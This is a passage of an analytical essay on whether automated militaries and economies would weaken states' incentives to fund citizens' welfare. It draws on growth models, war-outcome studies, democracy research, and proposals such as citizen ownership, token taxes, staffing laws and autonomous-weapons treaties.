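The table describes a single moment, but money spent on machines can also produce more machines. Suppose that β is 0 and that an economy grows by 20% a year if it reinvests everything. Next year's output is then this year's output plus 20% of whatever the state did not spend on welfare. Two rival states begin with the same output, and one spends a quarter of its output on welfare while the other spends nothing on it.

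| What happens to welfare spending | Welfare after 20 years, compared with the start | Output after 20 years, compared with the rival's | Output in the very long run, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its original amount | Same | 76% | 75% |
| Grows 5% a year | 2.7 times | 69% | 67% |
| Grows 10% a year | 6.7 times | 59% | 50% |
| Stays at a quarter of output | 16 times | 43% | Close to zero |

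A state that always gives a quarter of its output to welfare reinvests only three-quarters, so it grows at 15% a year instead of 20%. After 20 years, it has 43% of the output of a rival that started at the same size and reinvested everything. Because it still gives a quarter of its output to welfare, it can build only 32% as much machinery as the rival.

If welfare stays at its original amount, the gap stops widening. Output grows only by the 20% return on the money left after welfare, and none of that growth goes to welfare, so the money left grows by 20% a year, as fast as the rival's. The state can always afford three-quarters as many machines as its rival, which at this growth rate keeps it about nineteen months behind.

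The state also gains less over time from cutting a fixed amount of welfare. Abolishing welfare would free a quarter of the state's output for machines at first, but less than 1% after 20 years. The most dangerous period for citizens might therefore come early, when machines have already replaced them but have not yet made the country much richer.

The severity of competition depends on whether a government must give up growth in welfare or the existing standard of living. If rivalry only stops welfare from growing as fast as the economy, people can still live as well as before, or better, while the country becomes enormously rich. If the state must match a rival that spends nothing on welfare to survive, even the original standard of living is in danger, though only because of the gap that opened at the start.

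Democracies have not usually held welfare spending fixed, and in the decades after 1960 it grew much faster than their economies. Voters expect pensions to keep up with wages, and they want new medical treatments. Holding welfare constant in an economy that had grown 29-fold would leave citizens with under 1% of its output, which they might find intolerable even if nobody was poorer. In the model, however, a government could let welfare grow by 5% a year, doubling it every fourteen years, and still maintain output at two-thirds of its rival's in the long run.

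The cost of maintaining a fixed standard of living could change. Automated factories and AI doctors could reduce it greatly, but machines also need land, electricity and minerals, and their demand could raise the price of each. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which considers whether AI systems that multiply quickly could make basic necessities too expensive for people. If the cost of the same food and housing rose by 15% a year, a state that only maintained its citizens' original standard of living would fall behind as fast as one that always gave them a quarter of its output.

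These gaps also depend heavily on the growth rate. No large economy has sustained growth near 20% a year. If full reinvestment produced growth of only 3%, the state that spent a quarter of its output on welfare would still have 86% of its rival's output after 20 years.

### When machines cannot do every task

In the original formula, a state can make up for fewer people with more machines, at least to some extent. This may overstate how well machines can replace people. An army with a million drones and nobody to repair them would gain little from another million.

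Economists often describe such cases with a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

*P* = [(1 − β)(1 − *s*)^ρ + β*s*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily people and machines can replace each other. As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes the original formula. When ρ is far below 0, power depends mostly on whichever input is scarcer. Under this function, power is greatest when *s*/(1 − *s*) = (β/(1 − β))^σ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution. The next table uses ρ = −3, so σ = 1/4 and people and machines cannot easily replace each other.

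| Weight of people (β) | Best share for people, original formula | Best share, difficult replacement | How much weaker a 25% state is, original formula | How much weaker, difficult replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 45% | 0.6% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 32% | 13% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 24% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

When people are hard to replace, they remain valuable until β is almost zero. At β = 0.05, the state that spends 25% of its budget on people is weaker because it spends too little on them, whereas in the original formula it spends far too much. At β = 0.01, 25% is almost exactly the right amount. At β = 0, the same spending leaves the state 25% weaker.

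Decoupling would then come late and suddenly, once machines could do the last military task that required people. A defence ministry that studied the military value of schools might find no decline for years and then see that value disappear. That would make planning difficult, because a country can't retrain its teachers or redesign its pensions in a few months. But governments would also have a good military reason to keep investing in people until very late.

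If people and machines were perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), decoupling would happen early. The state should then spend all its money on whichever gives more power per dollar, so spending on people would stop helping as soon as machines became better value, even if people could still do the work.

Real armies probably contain both kinds of work. Machines may replace lorry drivers almost one for one, while repair crews and weapons designers remain necessary and hard to replace. Mass schooling could then lose military value early, and a small technical elite much later. A single β for the whole population cannot represent this difference.

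### What would survive a long contest?

In *Anti-Malthus* (2013), the economists Levine and Modica give a more general theory of how conflict selects among societies. They argue that in the long run conflict favours institutions that generate a lot of "free resources" and direct them to state power, rather than those that produce the largest population or the highest welfare. Free resources are the output left after a society has kept people alive, given them enough reason to produce, and paid for other claims such as transfer payments and luxuries for the elite.

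Suppose *N* people on a piece of land produce 10√*N* units of food and each needs one unit to live. A hundred people produce 100 units and eat them all. One person produces 10 and has 9 left over. Twenty-five people produce 50 and have 25 left over, the largest surplus possible. Conflict would favour a society well above subsistence, because one at subsistence would have no food to spare for an army.

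That is reassuring only while people produce the output. If machines on the same land produced 50 units regardless of how many people lived there, each additional person would reduce free resources by one unit, and selection would favour the smallest possible population. Levine and Modica do not discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from their definition of free resources once people no longer contribute to output or fighting.

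Their theory also gives a reason to doubt that welfare spending would put a state at a military disadvantage. Elite consumption weakens a state in the same way as welfare, so a democracy with a large welfare budget could be as strong as a corrupt rival with none.

People must also have no reason to abandon the arrangement, given what everyone else is doing. A state that cut off its engineers' families might look very strong until the engineers left. A powerful society that never tries to expand or recover lost land can slowly lose its territory to weaker invaders. The theory predicts that the strongest society that meets both conditions will dominate most of the time over the long run. The length of the long run is unspecified, so a government could be generous for a century without contradicting the theory.

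### How much does a stronger military help?

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied conflicts since 1948 and found that a 12% increase in military spending was associated with a 0.52% higher probability of winning. On average 61% of the participants won, so the chance of victory would rise from 61% to about 61.3%. A later page of the paper gives the same improvement for a 1% increase in spending, but their table supports 12%. They estimate that the probability rises by about 0.027 for each unit of the natural logarithm of spending, and a 12% increase is 0.113 units, which gives a rise of 0.003.

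By that estimate, spending 25% less would lower a state's chance of winning by only about 0.8 percentage points. Even a 38-fold increase would add only about ten points. If military spending had no other effect, competition would put almost no pressure on welfare.

But the study is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. The estimate comes from about 200 participants, mostly in civil conflicts, and only about 30% of conflicts in the data had a clear winner. The comparison includes no control variables and explains 3% of the variation in who won. It also uses each side's own spending rather than its spending relative to the enemy's, and a government can spend heavily but lose because its opponent spent more. Benmelech and Monteiro add that successful deterrence keeps some wars out of the data, which probably makes the true effect larger than their estimate.

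They also found that military spending affected casualties more than victory. Spending 12% more was associated with 3.4% fewer battle deaths on the spender's own side, though their method may exaggerate the effect. If the estimate is right, spending 25% less would mean about 9% more deaths. In a war between machines, the weaker side might lose more drones instead of more soldiers, which would worry voters less.

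A different study, *Who Wins Wars?*, suggests that money matters much more. Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025) examined 742 disputes between pairs of countries from 1977 to 2013. They used changes in world commodity prices, which give some countries a windfall for reasons usually unrelated to their armies. When the price of oil rises, for example, exporters gain money and importers lose it. They calculated each windfall from what the countries traded before the dispute began, so that the dispute itself would not affect the measure.

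A windfall worth 10% of GDP made a country 3.2 percentage points more likely to get the next better outcome (a draw instead of a defeat, or a win instead of a draw). Only about a tenth of the money reached the armed forces. If the money helped only through military spending, raising that spending by 10% of GDP would increase the chance by 32 percentage points.

Suppose a state moved 5% of its GDP from welfare to the armed forces, raising military spending from 3% to 8% of GDP. Federle and colleagues' estimate implies that its chance of a better outcome would be 16 percentage points higher, while Benmelech and Monteiro's implies that its chance of victory would be less than 3 points higher. The larger estimate deserves more weight for wars between states because it is based on disputes between states and is more likely to measure cause and effect. But it assumes that windfall money not spent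 on the military did not help, and the disputes were mostly small. The Kiel Institute's *Historical Data Shows*, a summary for the public, describes them as wars, although only about ten of the 742 (1.4%) were full wars.

Libya's wars with Chad show that money helps in war but does not guarantee victory. In the first war in the data, Libya had a windfall from oil and other commodities worth 143% of its GDP, and Libya won. Oil prices later collapsed, Libya could not pay cash for Soviet arms, and it lost in 1987. But Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, and its troops, who had French support, fought from Toyota pickup trucks.

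One limit of the model is that it counts all spending on machines as military power, so a welfare state starts with at least three-quarters of its rival's power. Real governments spend only a few percent of GDP on the armed forces. A government that suddenly moved a quarter of its output from welfare to weapons could therefore multiply its military budget many times. A rival would have much less time to respond than if both had been investing steadily for years.

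### Could robots make small gaps decisive?

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what happens when every weapon on each side of a battle can fire at the other side. The larger side has more weapons firing, and each of its weapons also comes under less fire. If the weapons are equally good, the larger side destroys the smaller and has √(*A*² − *B*²) weapons left, where *A* and *B* are the numbers that the larger and smaller sides started with.

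If 1,000 drones fought 750 under these conditions, the larger force would destroy all 750 and keep about 660 of its own. Against 870, it would still destroy them all and keep about 490. A side that started one battle with 13% fewer drones could therefore have none left for the next.

Past battles seldom fit Lanchester's assumptions. Defenders hid in trenches, generals surprised larger armies, and soldiers often retreated before they were destroyed. Automated forces might fit the assumptions better, especially in open air or at sea, where identical machines could concentrate quickly and fight until none remained. But better software, cheaper interceptors or a new form of jamming could each outweigh a 25% advantage in numbers.

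### States already survive much larger gaps

A gap of 25% is small compared with existing differences between countries. In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, an economy at the 75th percentile is more than 17 times as large as one at the 25th, and military spending at the 75th percentile is about 38 times that at the 25th. These figures combine different countries and years, but countries also differ greatly at any one time. Before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's economy was about a ninth the size of Russia's, and Ukraine has kept fighting with foreign help.

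Most small countries therefore cannot secure themselves by cutting welfare. If Denmark abolished every pension and spent the money on machines, it would still be far weaker than the United States. Its security depends on allies, distance and other countries' reluctance to attack. Cutting welfare matters much more between states of similar size, where a quarter more machines could change which side is stronger. Even a large lead could disappear if a fast-growing rival stopped all spending on its people. If a state had twice its rival's output and always spent a quarter of it on welfare, while the rival spent nothing on welfare and grew at 20% a year, the state would lose its lead in about 16 years.

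Conquest has also become rare. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but states have seldom disappeared since 1945. In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, conflicts between states occur in 3% of country-years and conflicts within states in 24%.

They also found little evidence that higher military spending protects states from each other. Higher spending was associated with a slightly lower risk of civil conflict years later, but had no discernible effect on direct conflict between states. When they included indirect conflict, such as arming another country's enemies, an 11% rise in two countries' combined military spending was associated with about a 5% lower risk of conflict between them ten years later. A weaker state may therefore face more trouble from rebels and proxies but not be much more likely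 to be invaded.

Nuclear weapons reduce the pressure further for the few states that have them, because a nuclear deterrent does not have to match the enemy's forces. If 50 surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, a state does not need more as its rival grows. As the economy grew, that deterrent would take up a smaller share of output, leaving more for both machines and people.

Nuclear deterrence would weaken if the rival learned to track every submarine or intercept nearly every missile. The number of warheads needed might then grow with the rival's industry, and a welfare state could fall too far behind to build enough. Nuclear weapons also protect a country's own survival better than they protect distant allies or sea routes, so a state could keep its independence and still lose much of its influence.

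### Fear and imitation

Rivalry can change how states treat their people without any state conquering another. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, compares this to aircraft design. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. Governments can likewise imagine a defeat and reform to avoid it. Dafoe argues that new technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

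Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers largely gave up firearms for about two centuries. The sea and the lack of a threatening neighbour let them keep a social order that would have been dangerous elsewhere. After American warships arrived, Japan reformed without being conquered. Weak competition may let states keep militarily harmful policies for a long time, but they may lose that freedom within a few years once competition grows stronger.

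If the strongest countries in 2045 have automated armies and poor citizens, frightened governments may copy them, as Japan copied Western schools and conscription. They may also copy policies that did not contribute to those countries' strength. For example, if a country cut its schools and then won a war because it had better software, others could still conclude that cutting schools had helped.

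An arms race could make citizens poorer even if neither side gained from it. In the model with β = 0, suppose two equally powerful states each spend 25% on people. If one cuts this to zero, it becomes a third stronger than the other. If both do, they are equal again, but their citizens have lost all of that spending. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Such states may pay for weapons throughout a long peace because each needs to deter the other. If both bought more machines, they would spend more without either becoming safer.

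*Superintelligence Strategy* expects governments to want above all to preserve their relative power. Such a government could react strongly to a military gap with a rival even if the gap was too small to decide a war. It also might not know how large the gap was, since the rival can hide its software and exaggerate its drone production. Fear could therefore put more pressure on welfare than the battlefield evidence justifies.

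But the fear of rivals varies over time. Dafoe notes that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, though warnings about falling behind an adversary still have force in domestic politics. *Technological Change and the International System* describes how rivalry sped up the adoption of earlier technologies. If rivalry also speeds up the automation of armies, the pressure on welfare would be strongest when tension between great powers is high, and much weaker during a long détente.

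A frightened government would not necessarily cut the spending with the least military value. It is politically easier to delay a new technical college, whose students would not graduate for ten years, than to cut pensions. If β were still positive, the delay could weaken the country in the 2040s, even though its leaders believed they were preparing for war.

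## What could keep governments investing in people anyway?

If machines replaced everything citizens contribute to military power, governments could still have reasons to pay for schools, clinics and pensions. Voters might insist on them, citizens might own some of the machines, or the law might require armies to keep employing people. Any of these could stop a government from neglecting its population, but the country would still have rivals that spent less on theirs. In the model, a country that protects a fixed standard of living ends up somewhat weaker than such a rival, while one that always spends a fixed share of output on welfare falls further behind every year.

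### Voters in rich democracies

Even if states extended the vote because they needed soldiers and workers, people who already have it can use it to protect themselves. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Boix counts 69 democracies that became dictatorships between 1800 and 2007. Half had incomes below $2,500 per person, a third had between $2,500 and $5,000, and none had more than $10,000.

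Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found a similar pattern in 1997. Democracies with incomes per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, had lasted a combined 736 years without a single collapse, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones had fallen. Rich democracies may still face some risk. If each had a 0.4% chance of collapsing each year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no collapse in 736 years, and each would have a nearly one in five chance of collapsing within fifty years. Hungary may be a recent exception. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classified it as an electoral autocracy, a state whose elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic, although its income per person was well above $10,000.

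The implications for AI depend on why wealth protects democracy. Boix argues that an extra dollar means less to people who are already rich, so as a country grows richer, its wealthiest citizens mind taxes less and have less reason to support a dictator who would abolish them. This would still be true if machines produced everything. But the rich democracies in these data also relied heavily on their citizens' work, so the data cannot separate the effect of wealth from that of workers' power to strike or quit.

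High income may also have protected democracy only because rich countries in the twentieth century were fairly equal. Boix doubts this, and cites a study of all sovereign countries since 1900 in which high development cancelled out the harm that inequality did to democratic stability. But full automation could produce far more inequality than any of those countries had, because all income from production would go to the owners of capital.

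Boix expects democracies to offset some of the harm automation does to voters, as long as the shock is not too sudden, because politicians who ignore that harm risk losing office. But AI companies that need few employees may oppose spending on health and education, and voters with no prospect of a well-paid AI job may ask for money instead of training. Welfare payments could therefore survive even as schools and universities lose support from both groups.

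Rich people could also use their money to gain far more political influence than other voters. Boix reports that the top 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of contributions to federal election campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40% in 2012. Union membership, which once gave workers an organized voice, has fallen in most rich countries.

A country can keep its elections whatever its rivals do, but its voters may not keep choosing welfare. In Aghion and colleagues' data, democracies under threat put more children in school, perhaps because schooling helped them win wars. If schooling no longer helped, voters might prefer spending on drones. They could still choose welfare over weapons, but elections would not protect them from the military risk of that choice.

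### Owning a share of the machines

Citizens who owned part of the AI economy would have an income even if nobody needed their work. Boix describes a "universal basic capital" that would give everyone a fixed amount of capital at birth, much as Thomas Paine proposed in the 1790s. Once they were adults, owners could spend the returns but not sell the capital, so they could not waste it. A tax on robots could pay for it. Boix would introduce it only if AI had already created a permanently unemployed class.

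Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a larger scheme in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, companies above a certain size would give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. The fund would distribute the money and shares to all adults. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and nobody sold any, citizens would own about 40% of those companies after twenty years.

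Many people would sell, however. In 1992 Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold the vouchers for very little. Boix's rule against spending the capital would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their wealth in an emergency.

The main objection is that whoever controls the army and police can take the shares back. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have often seized property. They add that those states still relied on people, which gave the victims some influence and limited how badly a government could treat everyone. An automated state might not have that limit. Shares in millions of private accounts are harder to take quietly than a single public fund, but owners who notice the theft still need a way to resist it.

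A government can also reduce payments without using force. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded public fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money because the state had a large budget deficit. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete for funding in the annual budget, like other state programmes.

War gives even democratic governments a strong reason to take their citizens' shares. In 1940 and 1941 the British Treasury made people sell it their American shares, because it needed dollars to buy American weapons. It paid the owners in sterling, so they lost control of their investments but not their savings. A government losing a war against an automated army might pay owners less.

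One state can introduce citizen ownership even if its rivals do not, although companies might move abroad to avoid giving up shares. Ownership does not make supporting people cheaper. If citizens owned a quarter of the machines and spent all the income from them, the country would reinvest as little as one that spent a quarter of its output on welfare. It would reinvest more if owners reinvested most of their income, which they might do if the economy was growing very fast.

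### Taxing AI where people use it

A state could also tax AI and spend the money on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold.

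To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumption, so a business that used AI to make something else would not pay it. Companies with revenue below a threshold would also be exempt. The money would go to the customer's country, regardless of where the data centre is, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

AI companies could avoid some of the tax by reporting too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the numbers in up to three stages. First, the cloud company would compare the reported count with its own records, without looking inside the model. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and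 colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods do not work yet, so enforcement today would require the third, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes their secrets. Companies that run open models on their own computers would be even harder to tax.

Many private customers pay a flat monthly fee or use AI for free, so the government would also need another way to value their tokens for the tax. Irwin and colleagues define the tax as a percentage of the price, so if more efficient models made tokens cheaper, revenue would fall unless people used many more of them. They say the tax on a given piece of work would stay the same if a model became more efficient, because the number of tokens would not change, but that is true only if the price per token also stays the same.

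The tax might not raise much at first. If Americans spent $100 billion a year on AI for their own use, a 10% tax would raise $10 billion, which is about $30 per person, or roughly 0.2% of federal revenue. The tax could pay for much more if AI services became a large part of what people buy.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early because they expect states to lose the incentive to look after citizens once most revenue comes from AI. A government that no longer needed its people would have little reason to pass such a law, but an existing law might survive the change. They also suggest applying the tax only once AI profits or economic growth become transformative, to protect innovation. A legislature could do both by passing the law now and delaying when it takes effect, but a later legislature could repeal it before then.

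A country can tax its own residents' use of AI without waiting for its rivals. The tax exempts business use, so an arms manufacturer would presumably not pay it, and it should do little to slow military production. Small countries might still need allies, because the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups such as the European Union would be harder to intimidate.

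Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if a government taxes AI and distributes the money, citizens come to depend on the government, which gains economic power over them. It could threaten to stop payments to people who protest, much as Gulf rulers use benefits to buy loyalty. Equal payments that officials have no power to withhold would reduce this danger as long as courts remained independent. Kulveit and colleagues still include taxes on AI among possible remedies, partly to subsidize human participation in important kinds of work.

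### Laws that keep people in armies

A government could also keep people necessary by law, for example by requiring a person to approve every attack or setting a minimum number of people for each group of machines. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is looser than either, since it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require someone to approve each strike.

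The highly automated force described earlier keeps 1,000 drones in the air with 900 people. If the law required an operator for every drone, the force would need 3,600 people. At $100,000 a year each, the extra 2,700 would cost $270 million. A rival without such a law could spend that money on 54,000 more drones at $5,000 each.

Waiting for approval would also slow the defence. If an officer takes ten seconds to approve an attack, an enemy drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres before the defence can fire. A weapon that needs approval may be useless when the enemy jams its radio link.

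Commanders could obey the law without giving people much control. An officer who approves 500 targets an hour has about seven seconds for each, and may simply accept whatever the software recommends. Kulveit and colleagues expect more of this sort of evasion the more burdensome the rules are. They add that such rules work much less well if only some countries adopt them, because the countries where people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. They therefore see limits on AI mostly as a way to gain time.

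A state can adopt these laws alone while they put it at little disadvantage, and at present they may even help it by keeping trained people in reserve. But the disadvantage grows as the machines improve, so a government would be most tempted to repeal the laws when citizens had come to depend on them.

Staffing laws would also do little for welfare unless they required very many people. Even if each drone had its own operator, Denmark could keep 10,000 in the air with 36,000 people, or 0.6% of its population, so it would still have little military reason to educate everyone else. If the machines needed a few people's approval to act, those people might be able to stop a coup, but that would do more to protect citizens' rights than their education.

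### Agreements between rivals

Rivals could agree to limit automated forces together, which would avoid the disadvantage of doing so alone. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. They last agreed on new binding rules in 2003.

A group of government experts has spent years on the question. In 2023 the member states told it to draft elements of an agreement "by consensus", without deciding in advance what kind of agreement it would be (UN, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

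On 29 October, 163 countries in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be binding, so the vote overstates support for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and some of those were only open to negotiating one.

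The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

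The countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the United States and Russia, as other countries did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That ban greatly reduced the use of mines, but rivalry has since weakened it. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all border Russia, which never joined, and they left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Countries that gave up autonomous weapons while a threatening neighbour kept them might leave such a treaty too.

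Even a binding treaty that everyone obeyed might not keep militaries dependent on large numbers of people. The talks are about whether a person controls an attack, and one person could control hundreds of drones. Robots could still do all the maintenance, supply and manufacturing. To keep many people necessary, rivals would have to limit how many machines each side had, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships.

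If rival states agreed on arms limits they could check, each could spend more on its people without falling behind, though the treaty would not require them to. Limits on drones would be harder to check than limits on battleships were, because a warehouse can hide thousands of drones and a software update could make a remotely controlled one autonomous. Large data centres are easier to find, as the satellite study of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia shows. But they also serve civilians, so a limit strict enough to restrain automated armies could slow the whole economy.
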